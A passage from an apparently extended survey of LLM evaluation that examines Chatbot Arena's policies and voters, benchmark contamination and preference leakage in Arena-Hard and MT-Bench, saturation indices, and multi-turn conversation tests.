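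The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), goes further in some respects. It marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has enough new votes, however many variants the company tried. A company that offers a model on the site before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ, as they did with Llama 4.

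Arena hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' two main proposals: publishing every variant's score and limiting the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. It still reports private results only to the company, and the only limit it states on the number of variants is its own capacity. The ranking may also have become harder for outsiders to check, because Arena now promises to release only portions of its data, whereas in 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking.

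Stricter rules on private testing wouldn't solve the whole problem. Hays and colleagues show that a company can gain from submitting near-identical copies of a model even if it releases every one, because each copy is another chance at a lucky score. They propose that companies rank their own models in advance. If votes reverse the order of two models, both get the lower of the two scores. A lucky copy then gains nothing, because its score drops to that of the model the company ranked above it.

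The academic project behind the ranking has also become a company, which took the name Arena in January 2026. It sells evaluations to businesses and to the labs whose models it ranks, and by June annualised revenue from these evaluations had reached $100 million. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Income from the labs is a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with the ranking.

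### Unequal sampling and retired models

Chatbot Arena doesn't show all models equally often. On one day in February 2025, GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 comparisons that Singh and colleagues collected, while the highest daily figure for the small company Reka was 5 of 151. Both are peaks from many small daily samples, so luck inflates them, but luck can't explain a tenfold difference.

Frequent appearances make a model's score more precise. By the formula above, the typical error is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 3.5 after 10,000. The company behind the model also gets more of the voters' prompts, which it can use in training. Frequent appearances don't directly raise the score, because the Bradley-Terry model accounts for the strength of opponents. The operators say they show the leading models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that their calculation corrects for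 the unequal rates.

Retiring models could distort the ranking more directly. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the prompts visitors sent while it was active, so a model that is good at code gets no credit for it if visitors ask for more code after it retires. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway changed the order of the others. Because the models' strengths differed greatly between the two tasks, the simulation shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on the real site.

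### Who votes and what they ask

Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give the number of each. The best public figures come from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which studied the site's log from May 2023 to August 2024. The log has about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 network addresses, an average of fewer than four per address. The most active 1% of addresses accounted for 22% of the votes the paper analysed. Addresses don't correspond exactly to people, since an office may share one and a traveller may use several.

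Singh and colleagues report that the voters are disproportionately developers, which may explain a surplus of puzzles and maths problems. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions are about *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, though the figures after August 2024 come only from comparisons involving Cohere's models.

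Chatbot Arena's prompts differ from a product's traffic partly because of how the site works. In 2025 it limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which is too short for a long contract. It also shares conversations with researchers and AI companies, and advises visitors to leave out sensitive information. Hospital discharge notes, bank customers' transactions and unreleased code are therefore mostly absent, although such material may make up most of what a product handles. A team can roughly estimate the mismatch by comparing its own logs with the site's published prompts on language, length, number of turns and share of code.

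Voters also respond to presentation. When the operators first adjusted the ranking for length and formatting in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment doesn't show how often voters preferred a wrong answer, because nobody had marked the answers as right or wrong. Such votes may be common when work is hard to check. In Sun and colleagues' small sample of data analyses, users often chose the report with better figures over the more correct one.

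### The case for the votes

The votes still have advantages that few other public sources combine. Voters write their own prompts and don't know which models they are comparing. LMArena argues that a steady supply of new questions makes the ranking less prone to contamination than a fixed test. This is largely true, although about a fifth of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received through Cohere's models were duplicates or close copies of others, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

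Large vote counts also make the scores more precise. With 30,000 votes, a score is typically off by only 2 points. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) reports that reversing the order of two well-separated models can take up to about 2,000 forged votes, though the closest pairs have no such protection. Arena now lists the best and worst rank that the uncertainty allows for each model, next to its rank. If two models' ranges overlap widely, their order on Arena is poor evidence for or against a benchmark that reverses it.

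Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the votes are consistent. They analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that hadn't changed, such as dated versions of GPT-4. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, even though voters and prompts kept changing. This suggests that shifts in the prompts did little to reorder models that remained on the site. However, the share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. The researchers also used the same votes to determine which model was stronger. Voters who consistently preferred longer answers would also produce a stable result.

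Over the same period, voters became much harder to please. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share also rose among people who kept voting from the same address, so new visitors can't fully explain the increase. Differences in the difficulty, language and type of prompts explained very little of it.

Higher Chatbot Arena scores don't necessarily mean happier users. By the site's ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of comparisons in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023, so visitors were no more likely to find an acceptable answer.

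## Evidence of leaked questions and of training towards the judge

A model's MT-Bench or Arena-Hard score can rise more than its usefulness does. The model may have seen the test questions in training (contamination). It may have trained on other prompts from the same source as the test, which is practice that doesn't carry over to a product with different users. Or its developer may have trained it on answers or preferences from the judge or a related model, so that it writes in a style the judge favours. Researchers have produced the last two effects in experiments on Arena-Hard, but the evidence for leaked questions comes almost entirely from other benchmarks.

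MT-Bench and Arena-Hard mostly have no answer key to memorise, so a leaked question helps less than it would on MMLU. A developer also needs a good answer to train on, though any strong model can supply one. Leaks affect small tests the most. If a model memorised good answers to ten of MT-Bench's 80 questions, and this raised both grades on each by two points, its final score would rise by 0.25 (20 × 2 / 160). That is close to the median gain of about 0.3 that Anand found in published papers. Users would see no improvement unless they asked the same questions.

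### Searching the training data

The simplest check is to search the training data for the text of the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical version. A program looks for runs of eight tokens that a document shares with a test question, gives rare runs more weight, and removes documents that score above a threshold. It removed 88,625 documents. Matches were rare, at 0.01% or less in 35 of the 37 datasets that had any. According to the report, the program can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

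Overlap between test questions and training data is also a poor guide to how much a leak raised scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 95% of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, as contaminated and estimated that this raised scores by 26 to 41 points. On the maths test MATH, it found a lot of overlap but no gain.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for duplicates that the overlap check misses because they pose the same problem in different words. They searched about 260 GB of training data for Olmo 3, whose developers publish that data. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. The best existing filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters combined removed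 11% of them, and under 1% of the MBPP duplicates. The search also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data but missed these copies, and have since fixed the error.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples each, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than after the clean training. They modelled the amount of rewording on what they found for MBPP, which asks for very common tasks such as flattening a nested list. They found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment may overstate the usual effect on less familiar tests.

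### Rewording the questions and writing new ones

If a model has memorised the wording of a question, it should do worse when the wording changes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested this with six models and 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o rewrote each question to describe its subject indirectly instead of naming it, and the models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.

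This is weak evidence of contamination, because an indirect question may be harder. In a second version, which only paraphrased the questions, most models' scores fell, but GPT-4o scored nine points higher than on the originals. GPT-4o had written the paraphrases, so the wording may have suited it. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test probably recorded its answers incorrectly.

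The same paper reports that, on average across the models, 72.5% of 513 MMLU questions showed signs of memorisation. A question counted if the model restored a missing word or at least half of a missing wrong option. The paper compares this with a chance rate near zero, but a capable reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The paper's web search, which required both overlapping text and the correct answer, flagged 13.8%.

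In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models garble 100 multiple-choice questions before answering them. Several models did better with the garbled versions than with faithful copies. The paper suggests that the fragments helped the models recall the test. However, some garbled conditions also combined several rewrites of each question, and this extra processing could also have helped.

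Using new questions avoids the problem of changing an old one. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which has models generate its questions, found exact matches online for only 2% of them, fewer than for fixed benchmarks. A model that does much worse on new questions than on equally difficult old ones has probably seen the old ones. However, making the two sets equally difficult is hard, and the comparison can miss leaks of reworded questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 more heavily on reworded questions from half of MuSR, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves, so new questions of the same type would probably have shown no gap.

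### Testing the model from outside

Nobody outside the company can search a commercial model's training data, so auditors infer its contents from the model's behaviour. In one method, they compare how well the model predicts a test text on its own and after other examples from the same test. The examples usually improve its predictions of unfamiliar text, but if the model has memorised the text, they help less or even make the predictions worse.

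Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this method and two others on 25 models, mostly with known training data. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. One detector wrongly flagged all three sizes of OLMo 2 as having trained on part of MMLU. The detectors usually had 1,000 to 2,000 texts, far more than MT-Bench's 80 questions or Arena-Hard's 500. The study didn't cover tests with free-form answers.

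A newer method needs only 100 texts and no access to the model's internal probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tested it on 11 open models in *Uncovering the Tells*. Given one dataset the model had trained on and one it hadn't, the method ranked the first as more contaminated about 95% of the time. But it gave no clear result on any of the five models they reached through commercial services. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text.

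Some models can reproduce benchmark material from memory. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned other models for up to 15 turns about a coding benchmark built from real bug fixes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or the wording of the task in some cases. Reproducing this material is much better evidence of exposure than a drop in score after questions are reworded, but it doesn't measure how much exposure raised the scores, and a model that can't recite a question may still have benefited from training on it.

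### What is known about MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

No one seems to have published a test of whether current commercial models were trained on MT-Bench's 80 questions or Arena-Hard's 500. They could have been, since both sets have been public for years. Companies that served their own models on Chatbot Arena may also have had some of Arena-Hard's prompts before the benchmark existed because, as Singh and colleagues point out, these companies receive every prompt sent to their models there.

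*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) checked its own training data, about 13,000 prompts, against five benchmarks, including Arena-Hard 2.0. It removed 27 prompts, but none of the 27 matched Arena-Hard. The dataset is small, however, and the check relied on shared wording.

Arena-Hard's close match with human votes in 2024 also leaves the question open. All 20 models in that comparison were already on Chatbot Arena when the benchmark came out, so they, unlike later models, could not have trained on the published version.

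### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training a model on conversations from Chatbot Arena, the site that Arena-Hard's prompts come from. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model for the same number of steps. Chatbot Arena conversations made up none, 30% or 70% of the training data, and Cohere's usual mix of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks made up the rest. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

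| Share of Chatbot Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU fell slightly. Most of the gain came from the first 30%, so a modest amount of such data can make a large difference. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the site's data, but outsiders can't see how much of it the companies train on.

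Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Chatbot Arena. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because MMLU is a poor measure of what users gain, as the original MT-Bench study showed. Human votes on prompts from other sources would have been a better check. The experiment also changed both the training prompts and the answers, so better answers may explain part of the gains. Near-copies of test prompts in the training data may explain some of them too, since Chatbot Arena users often repeat earlier prompts.

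*Arena Learning* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated Chatbot Arena battles, and the model's scores on other tests rose as well. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which also relies on an LLM judge, rose from 8.2% to 34.2%, and its average on a set of tests with answer keys rose from 57.75 to 68.08. Singh and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and changed only the mix, but these figures compare the model before and after several rounds of extra training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the type of prompt.

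One argument for training on typical user prompts is that it is a sensible way to serve users. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask for code, explanations and letters, and so do the customers of many products. Spiesberger and colleagues make the more general point that developers may not need a model that copes with unfamiliar tasks if they can include every common task in its training. They accept this as a valid aim but think developers should disclose it.

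Their own results are mixed. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, from 55% to 67%, so the model had learned something useful beyond the test. Training on reworded MuSR questions didn't help with a related set of detective puzzles, but the model did little better than guessing on those puzzles before the training, so they may have been too hard to reveal any benefit.

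The reply is strongest for a general assistant whose users resemble Chatbot Arena's visitors, because training on the site's prompts and the higher score are both relevant to them. It is weaker for an insurer choosing between two models when only one has had that training. That model will score higher on Arena-Hard but may be no better at explaining an insurance policy.

### Preference leakage

Many developers train a model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model, or one closely related to it, later serves as the judge, it may favour the model trained on its answers for reasons unrelated to quality. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this effect and measured it on Arena-Hard. It differs from self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers.

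They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small base model on each set of answers. Each teacher then judged its own student against another teacher's student. For students A and B, with W_AB as the win rate that B's teacher gives to student A, the preference leakage score simplifies to:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA} - W_{AB}}{W_{AA} + W_{AB}} + \frac{W_{BB} - W_{BA}}{W_{BB} + W_{BA}}\right)$$

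If two students are equally good and each teacher gives its own student 64% of the wins, the score is 28%. These are the Arena-Hard results for two different base models:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −1.5% | 1.0% |

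Li, Sun and colleagues describe the problem as widespread, but both pairs with high scores include Gemini, so the results may mostly reflect how Gemini's judgments differ from those of the other two models. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't rule out the problem for that pair, because the score measures disagreement between two judges and would also be near zero if both overrated the same style.

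The effect shrinks as the link between teacher and judge weakens. With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell from 28.7% to 10.1% when other models from the same series did the judging, and to 3.3% with models from older series. It was also much smaller, at 7.7%, when the students trained for a single round on the teachers' choices between two answers instead of copying the teachers' own answers. A team that tunes towards one judge for many rounds could see a larger effect.

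Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier could identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep the content, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style control should therefore remove some of the bias.

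The best evidence that leakage makes a judge less accurate comes from a smaller test with human labels, some of them from MT-Bench. Li, Sun and colleagues chose comparisons in which one answer came from a model they count as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer at a rate 17.8 percentage points higher than it wrongly chose the other answer. A general bias towards certain formatting could produce the same gap. Still, GPT-4 was MT-Bench's judge, so the early MT-Bench scores for Vicuna and Alpaca may have been somewhat too high.

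The effect looks small on a real leaderboard. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 judge, than in Chatbot Arena's votes, though this sample is too small to say much about the cause.

### Remedies and their costs

Keeping the questions secret prevents direct leaks but does little to prevent the four other kinds of contamination listed in *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026). A model may have trained on the documents behind the questions, learned of events that the questions ask it to predict, practised many questions of the same pattern, or looked up the answers during the test. The last doesn't apply to a chat benchmark run without search or other tools, but practice on similar questions clearly does. Training towards a judge isn't on the list, because it gives the model no information about the answers.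 Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since testing a hosted model means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

Private tests also take a lot of work. OpenAI says it is "resource-intensive" to have experts write tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. Switching to another public test takes less work, but the new test may not stay useful for long. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and after a review in which five engineers checked each suspect task, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

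Arena-Hard's questions are relatively easy to replace, because its selection procedure is largely automatic. But scores on a new set can't be compared with old ones, so the older models have to be rerun, at up to $25 each in 2024 prices. The new ranking also has to be checked against human votes, because version 2.0 has matched them much less closely than the earlier version did. Using new prompts from Chatbot Arena also doesn't solve the problem of models having trained on other prompts from the site.

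Rewording the questions is the cheapest remedy, though it would roughly double the cost of an Arena-Hard run. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the new wording before scoring, then reporting results for both the original and reworded questions, with confidence intervals. Comparing the two can expose a model that memorised the exact wording, but not one that was trained on many variations of the same questions.

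The obvious remedy for preference leakage is a judge unrelated to the model that wrote the training data. Developers tuning their own model can usually choose one because they know where the data came from, but most companies keep their training data secret, so people comparing commercial models usually don't know which judges are unrelated. Li, Sun and colleagues also tried correcting GPT-4's verdicts. Changing its instructions didn't help, but an adjustment based on a separate set of examples cut the gap in error rates from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

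A developer can also hold back some of its users' conversations and have people compare the old and new models' answers to them. If the Arena-Hard score rises by ten points and people can't tell which model is better, the tuning has probably done little for those users. Human labels cost more than a judge's, but a few hundred are enough to detect a large improvement.

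## Measurements of saturation

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Leaked questions or ordinary progress can cause this. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that models master the easy questions first as they improve. Questions that every strong model gets right no longer help to rank those models, so the ranking depends on fewer questions.

### How gaps shrink below the noise

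Suppose two models, A and B, take a test of 500 questions with an answer key. Later, their successors take the same test and make a tenth as many mistakes. The last column gives the chance that A would beat B on a fresh set of 500 similar questions.

| | A's score (95% interval) | B's score (95% interval) | Chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 60% (55.7 to 64.3) | 70% (66.0 to 74.0) | Under 0.1% |
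| Successors | 96% (94.3 to 97.7) | 97% (95.5 to 98.5) | About 17% |

B makes a quarter fewer mistakes than A in both rows. But the gap has shrunk from ten points to one, while the intervals have only shrunk to about 40% of their earlier width, so they now overlap. If ten models scored between 96% and 97%, their order would be mostly luck. The difference could still matter in production. If a company handles a million similar requests a month, A fails on 40,000 of them and B on 30,000.

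The highest score a model can realistically reach on a benchmark is often below 100%, because answer keys contain faults. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, a test in which AI agents reproduce the results of published research. For one question, the key listed only a university's abbreviation, so the researchers decided to accept the full name too. When few of a model's answers are marked wrong, faults like this can account for many of them.

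Arena-Hard has no answer key and scores a model by its win rate against a baseline model. When the baseline is weak, all strong models score close to the 100% maximum. For example, if the judge would prefer model A to model B in 60% of direct comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that B wins 40% of its comparisons with a baseline that A beats 50% of the time. Against a weaker baseline that A beats 95% of the time, B wins 92.7%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 2.3. A stronger baseline can therefore reduce saturation without changing the prompts. This isn't possible for MT-Bench, which has no baseline and a maximum grade of 10.

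### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks, most of them from the model reports of large developers. Their index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \quad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \quad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here n is the number of questions and SE is the expected noise in the gap. The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high.

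On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best scored 98.2%. The noise calculated from the formula is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

The usual formula for the noise would divide by n, not by its square root. Taking the square root treats a test of 500 questions as if it had only 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost automatically. But it also overstates the noise. Recalculating the index for the five benchmarks they describe in detail, with every question counted, gives very different values:

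| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with every question counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks keep the same label under this change, although the two sets of values rank the benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for supporting the claim that "nearly half" are saturated.

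An ordinary significance test requires a gap of about two standard errors. When every question is counted, the gap on MATH-500 is 1.4 standard errors, so its top models are hard to tell apart. The gap on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is 2.9, so its "high" label looks wrong.

The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the top of the scale. LiveBench has the highest value in the table, but its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. Scores can spread out again after a technical breakthrough, and Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

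### Which properties go with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues write in their summary that saturation increases with a benchmark's age, and in their introduction that age and test size "strongly predict" it. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), describes the age trend as modest and not statistically significant, which is right for the simple comparison between age groups. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, and relabelling a few benchmarks would erase that difference.

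The stronger claim comes from a regression on age, test size, format, language and other properties, in which age and test size had the most consistent effects. But the regression fits at least nine properties to only 60 benchmarks, so its results could easily fail to hold for others. Age probably has some effect, but "strongly predict" overstates it. A new benchmark isn't a safe choice, since more than 40% of the youngest ones already counted as saturated.

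The formula for the index includes test size (n), so part of the effect of test size on the index is built in. Larger tests do reduce noise, but the regression adds little evidence for that.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping a test private doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question. Their comparison of formats is more informative because it covers 31 open-ended benchmarks and 28 closed ones, such as multiple-choice tests. Saturation was about equally common in both groups, so the free-form answers in MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are unlikely to protect them from it. Benchmarks written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of similar age.

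The 60 benchmarks include Arena-Hard but not MT-Bench. Arena-Hard's value should be treated with extra caution because the noise formula is designed for tests scored by the share of correct answers. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that judged scores need their own noise estimates.

### The Benchmark Health Index

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated 158 benchmarks using the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The index gives roughly equal weight to how well a benchmark separates models, how much room their scores leave for improvement, and how many capable models have a reported result. Arena-Hard ranked 73rd. MT-Bench isn't on the list, most likely because fewer than the required three reports gave a score for it.

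Arena-Hard scores were fairly well spread out. Among the 13 models with reported scores, 67 of the 78 possible pairs differed by more than the index's threshold. However, the threshold is only 2% of the range of scores, probably a point or less. Rerunning Arena-Hard 2.0 unchanged moved Yorke's total by 1.2 points, so some of those 67 differences could be noise.

Arena-Hard scored only 0.17 for remaining room, on a scale from 0 to 1. The underlying figures imply an average score of about 83, weighted toward stronger models. A score of 83 would have topped the leaderboard in April 2024. The list has a single entry for Arena-Hard, so it may mix the original with version 2.0, whose tougher baseline produces lower scores. If so, the average on the original alone would be higher.

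The two indices disagree about LiveCodeBench. Akhtar and colleagues rate it as highly saturated, while Zhu and colleagues rank its sixth version 6th of 158. One reason is that Akhtar and colleagues compare only the top five models, while Zhu and colleagues compare all 56 that reported a score. A benchmark that doesn't help in choosing among the five best models can still separate them very well from cheaper ones.

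Zhu and colleagues also found that their index tends to fall with a benchmark's age, with a correlation of −0.44. This suggests that age has a moderate effect, although the index measures adoption as well as saturation.

### How MT-Bench and Arena-Hard filled up

MT-Bench had little room for higher scores from the start. In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10, with GPT-4 itself as the judge. That left 1.01 points, about the smallest difference that Anand estimates MT-Bench can detect with one judge, so even a perfect score would barely have shown a reliable lead over GPT-4. Ten months later, MT-Bench separated fewer than a quarter of the pairs of models that LMSYS tested.

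LMSYS designed Arena-Hard to fix this and listed "Frequent Updates" among its advantages. On the first leaderboard, in April 2024, GPT-4-Turbo led with a score of 82.6. The prompts and the baseline then stayed the same for a year while models improved.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page shows how saturated the original benchmark had become, with results for 72 models up to late 2024. The scores are average verdicts, not win rates. A score of 0.5 means parity with the baseline, and 1 means the judge found the model's answer much better every time.

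| Model | Average verdict |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.791 |
| o1-preview | 0.775 |
| Athene-V2-Chat | 0.716 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 0.715 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.714 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.685 |

GPT-4-Turbo's 0.685 corresponds to its win rate of 82.6, so o1-mini's win rate was probably around 90. The two o1 models still stood out from the rest, but the next three models' scores were within 0.002 of each other. If verdicts on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.25, each average has a standard error of about 0.011, more than five times the gap between those three. A developer couldn't have used these scores to choose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an open model with 70 billion parameters.

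Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard, released in April 2025, uses a stronger baseline, which restored a lot of room for higher scores. In results from September 2025 on Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* page, DeepSeek R1 scored 57.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54.2 and Qwen3-32B 44. The page collects scores from research papers, and its top entries include experimental research models, so it is a poor guide to the scores the best models could reach.

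### Where they stand in 2026

The frequent updates didn't continue. In May 2026, LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page still listed the dataset's last update as 1 May 2025. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, ranked as high as 7th in Yorke's October 2026 runs, which suggests that the other published results are dated. Scores for the newest leading models don't seem to be public.

Developers rarely report Arena-Hard any more. Zhu and colleagues' data show what they report instead:

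| Benchmark | What it tests | Models with a reported score, of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 74 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 61 |
| SWE-bench | Fixing bugs in real software | 57 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 56 |
| Tau2-bench Telecom | Simulated customer service | 25 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 24 |
| MultiChallenge | Conversations of several turns | 15 |
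| Arena-Hard | Single chat prompts, scored by a judge | 13 |

The four most common tests in the table mostly have answers that a program can check, and none of them covers ordinary chat. Not all of them have more room left than Arena-Hard, since GPQA Diamond scores 0.16 on that measure and AIME 2025 scores 0.12. Someone building a writing assistant now learns less about how well a model writes from a typical model report.

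Developers may omit a test score even if they don't consider the test saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report scores for neither MMLU nor MATH-500, and warns that developers may also leave out a test because of its cost or to present a model favourably. Arena-Hard's two incompatible versions may also deter developers from reporting scores on it.

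Researchers still use MT-Bench's human labels to study LLM judges, and teams developing training methods still report Arena-Hard 2.0 scores. In January 2026, a contributor proposed adding Arena-Hard 2.0 to an NVIDIA evaluation toolkit. The proposal's summary on GitHub lists o3-mini as both judge and baseline, so the model would be grading its own answers. O3-mini also isn't one of the recommended judges.

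Arena, the site behind Arena-Hard, has focused on human votes. In November 2025, it added an Expert ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of visitors' prompts, because its Hard category had grown to include about a third of all prompts. The new ranking should separate strong models better.

### What a saturated test is still good for

*EvalSafetyGap* suggests keeping saturated tests as a coarse filter. Suppose a team has eight candidate models with MT-Bench scores of 9.2, 9.1, 9.0, 8.9, 8.9, 8.7, 7.1 and 6.4. If the benchmark can detect a difference of about one point, the team can drop the last two after spending around $80 to have all eight judged. It still knows almost nothing about how the other six rank, so it needs a different test to choose among them.

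A saturated test can still catch regressions, because the score of a model near the ceiling can fall a long way. For example, if a team compresses a model to make it cheaper to run and its MT-Bench score drops from 9.0 to 7.5, the compression has probably made the model worse.

Arena-Hard is more sensitive to regressions when the team uses the current version of its own model as the baseline instead of the standard one. Suppose the current version wins 95% of its comparisons with o3-mini, and an update loses to the current version in 60% of direct comparisons. The update still scores 92.7 against o3-mini, a drop of 2.3 points that could be mistaken for noise. It scores 40 against the current version, which is ten points below parity and detectable with 500 prompts.

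Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if the test is sound and the models have mastered the task. When several models answer nearly all of a company's own test questions correctly, the company can reasonably choose the cheapest or fastest. Near-perfect MT-Bench grades don't justify the same conclusion, because the judge may simply have missed the mistakes.

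## Simulated conversations of more than two turns

An MT-Bench follow-up is a new request, such as rewriting a travel post, and the model already has everything it needs to respond. Users of real products often leave out information, mention a requirement late, change their minds, or expect the model to remember a nut allergy from six messages ago. If the model can use tools, an early mistake such as cancelling the wrong order can spoil the rest of the conversation. Researchers have built longer tests around these situations, but many of the tests use a second language model to play the user, and it may not behave much like a customer.

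### Splitting an instruction into pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took complete instructions from existing tests and gave them to models one piece at a time. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready, and supplies the other facts in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, and must later correct this to five.

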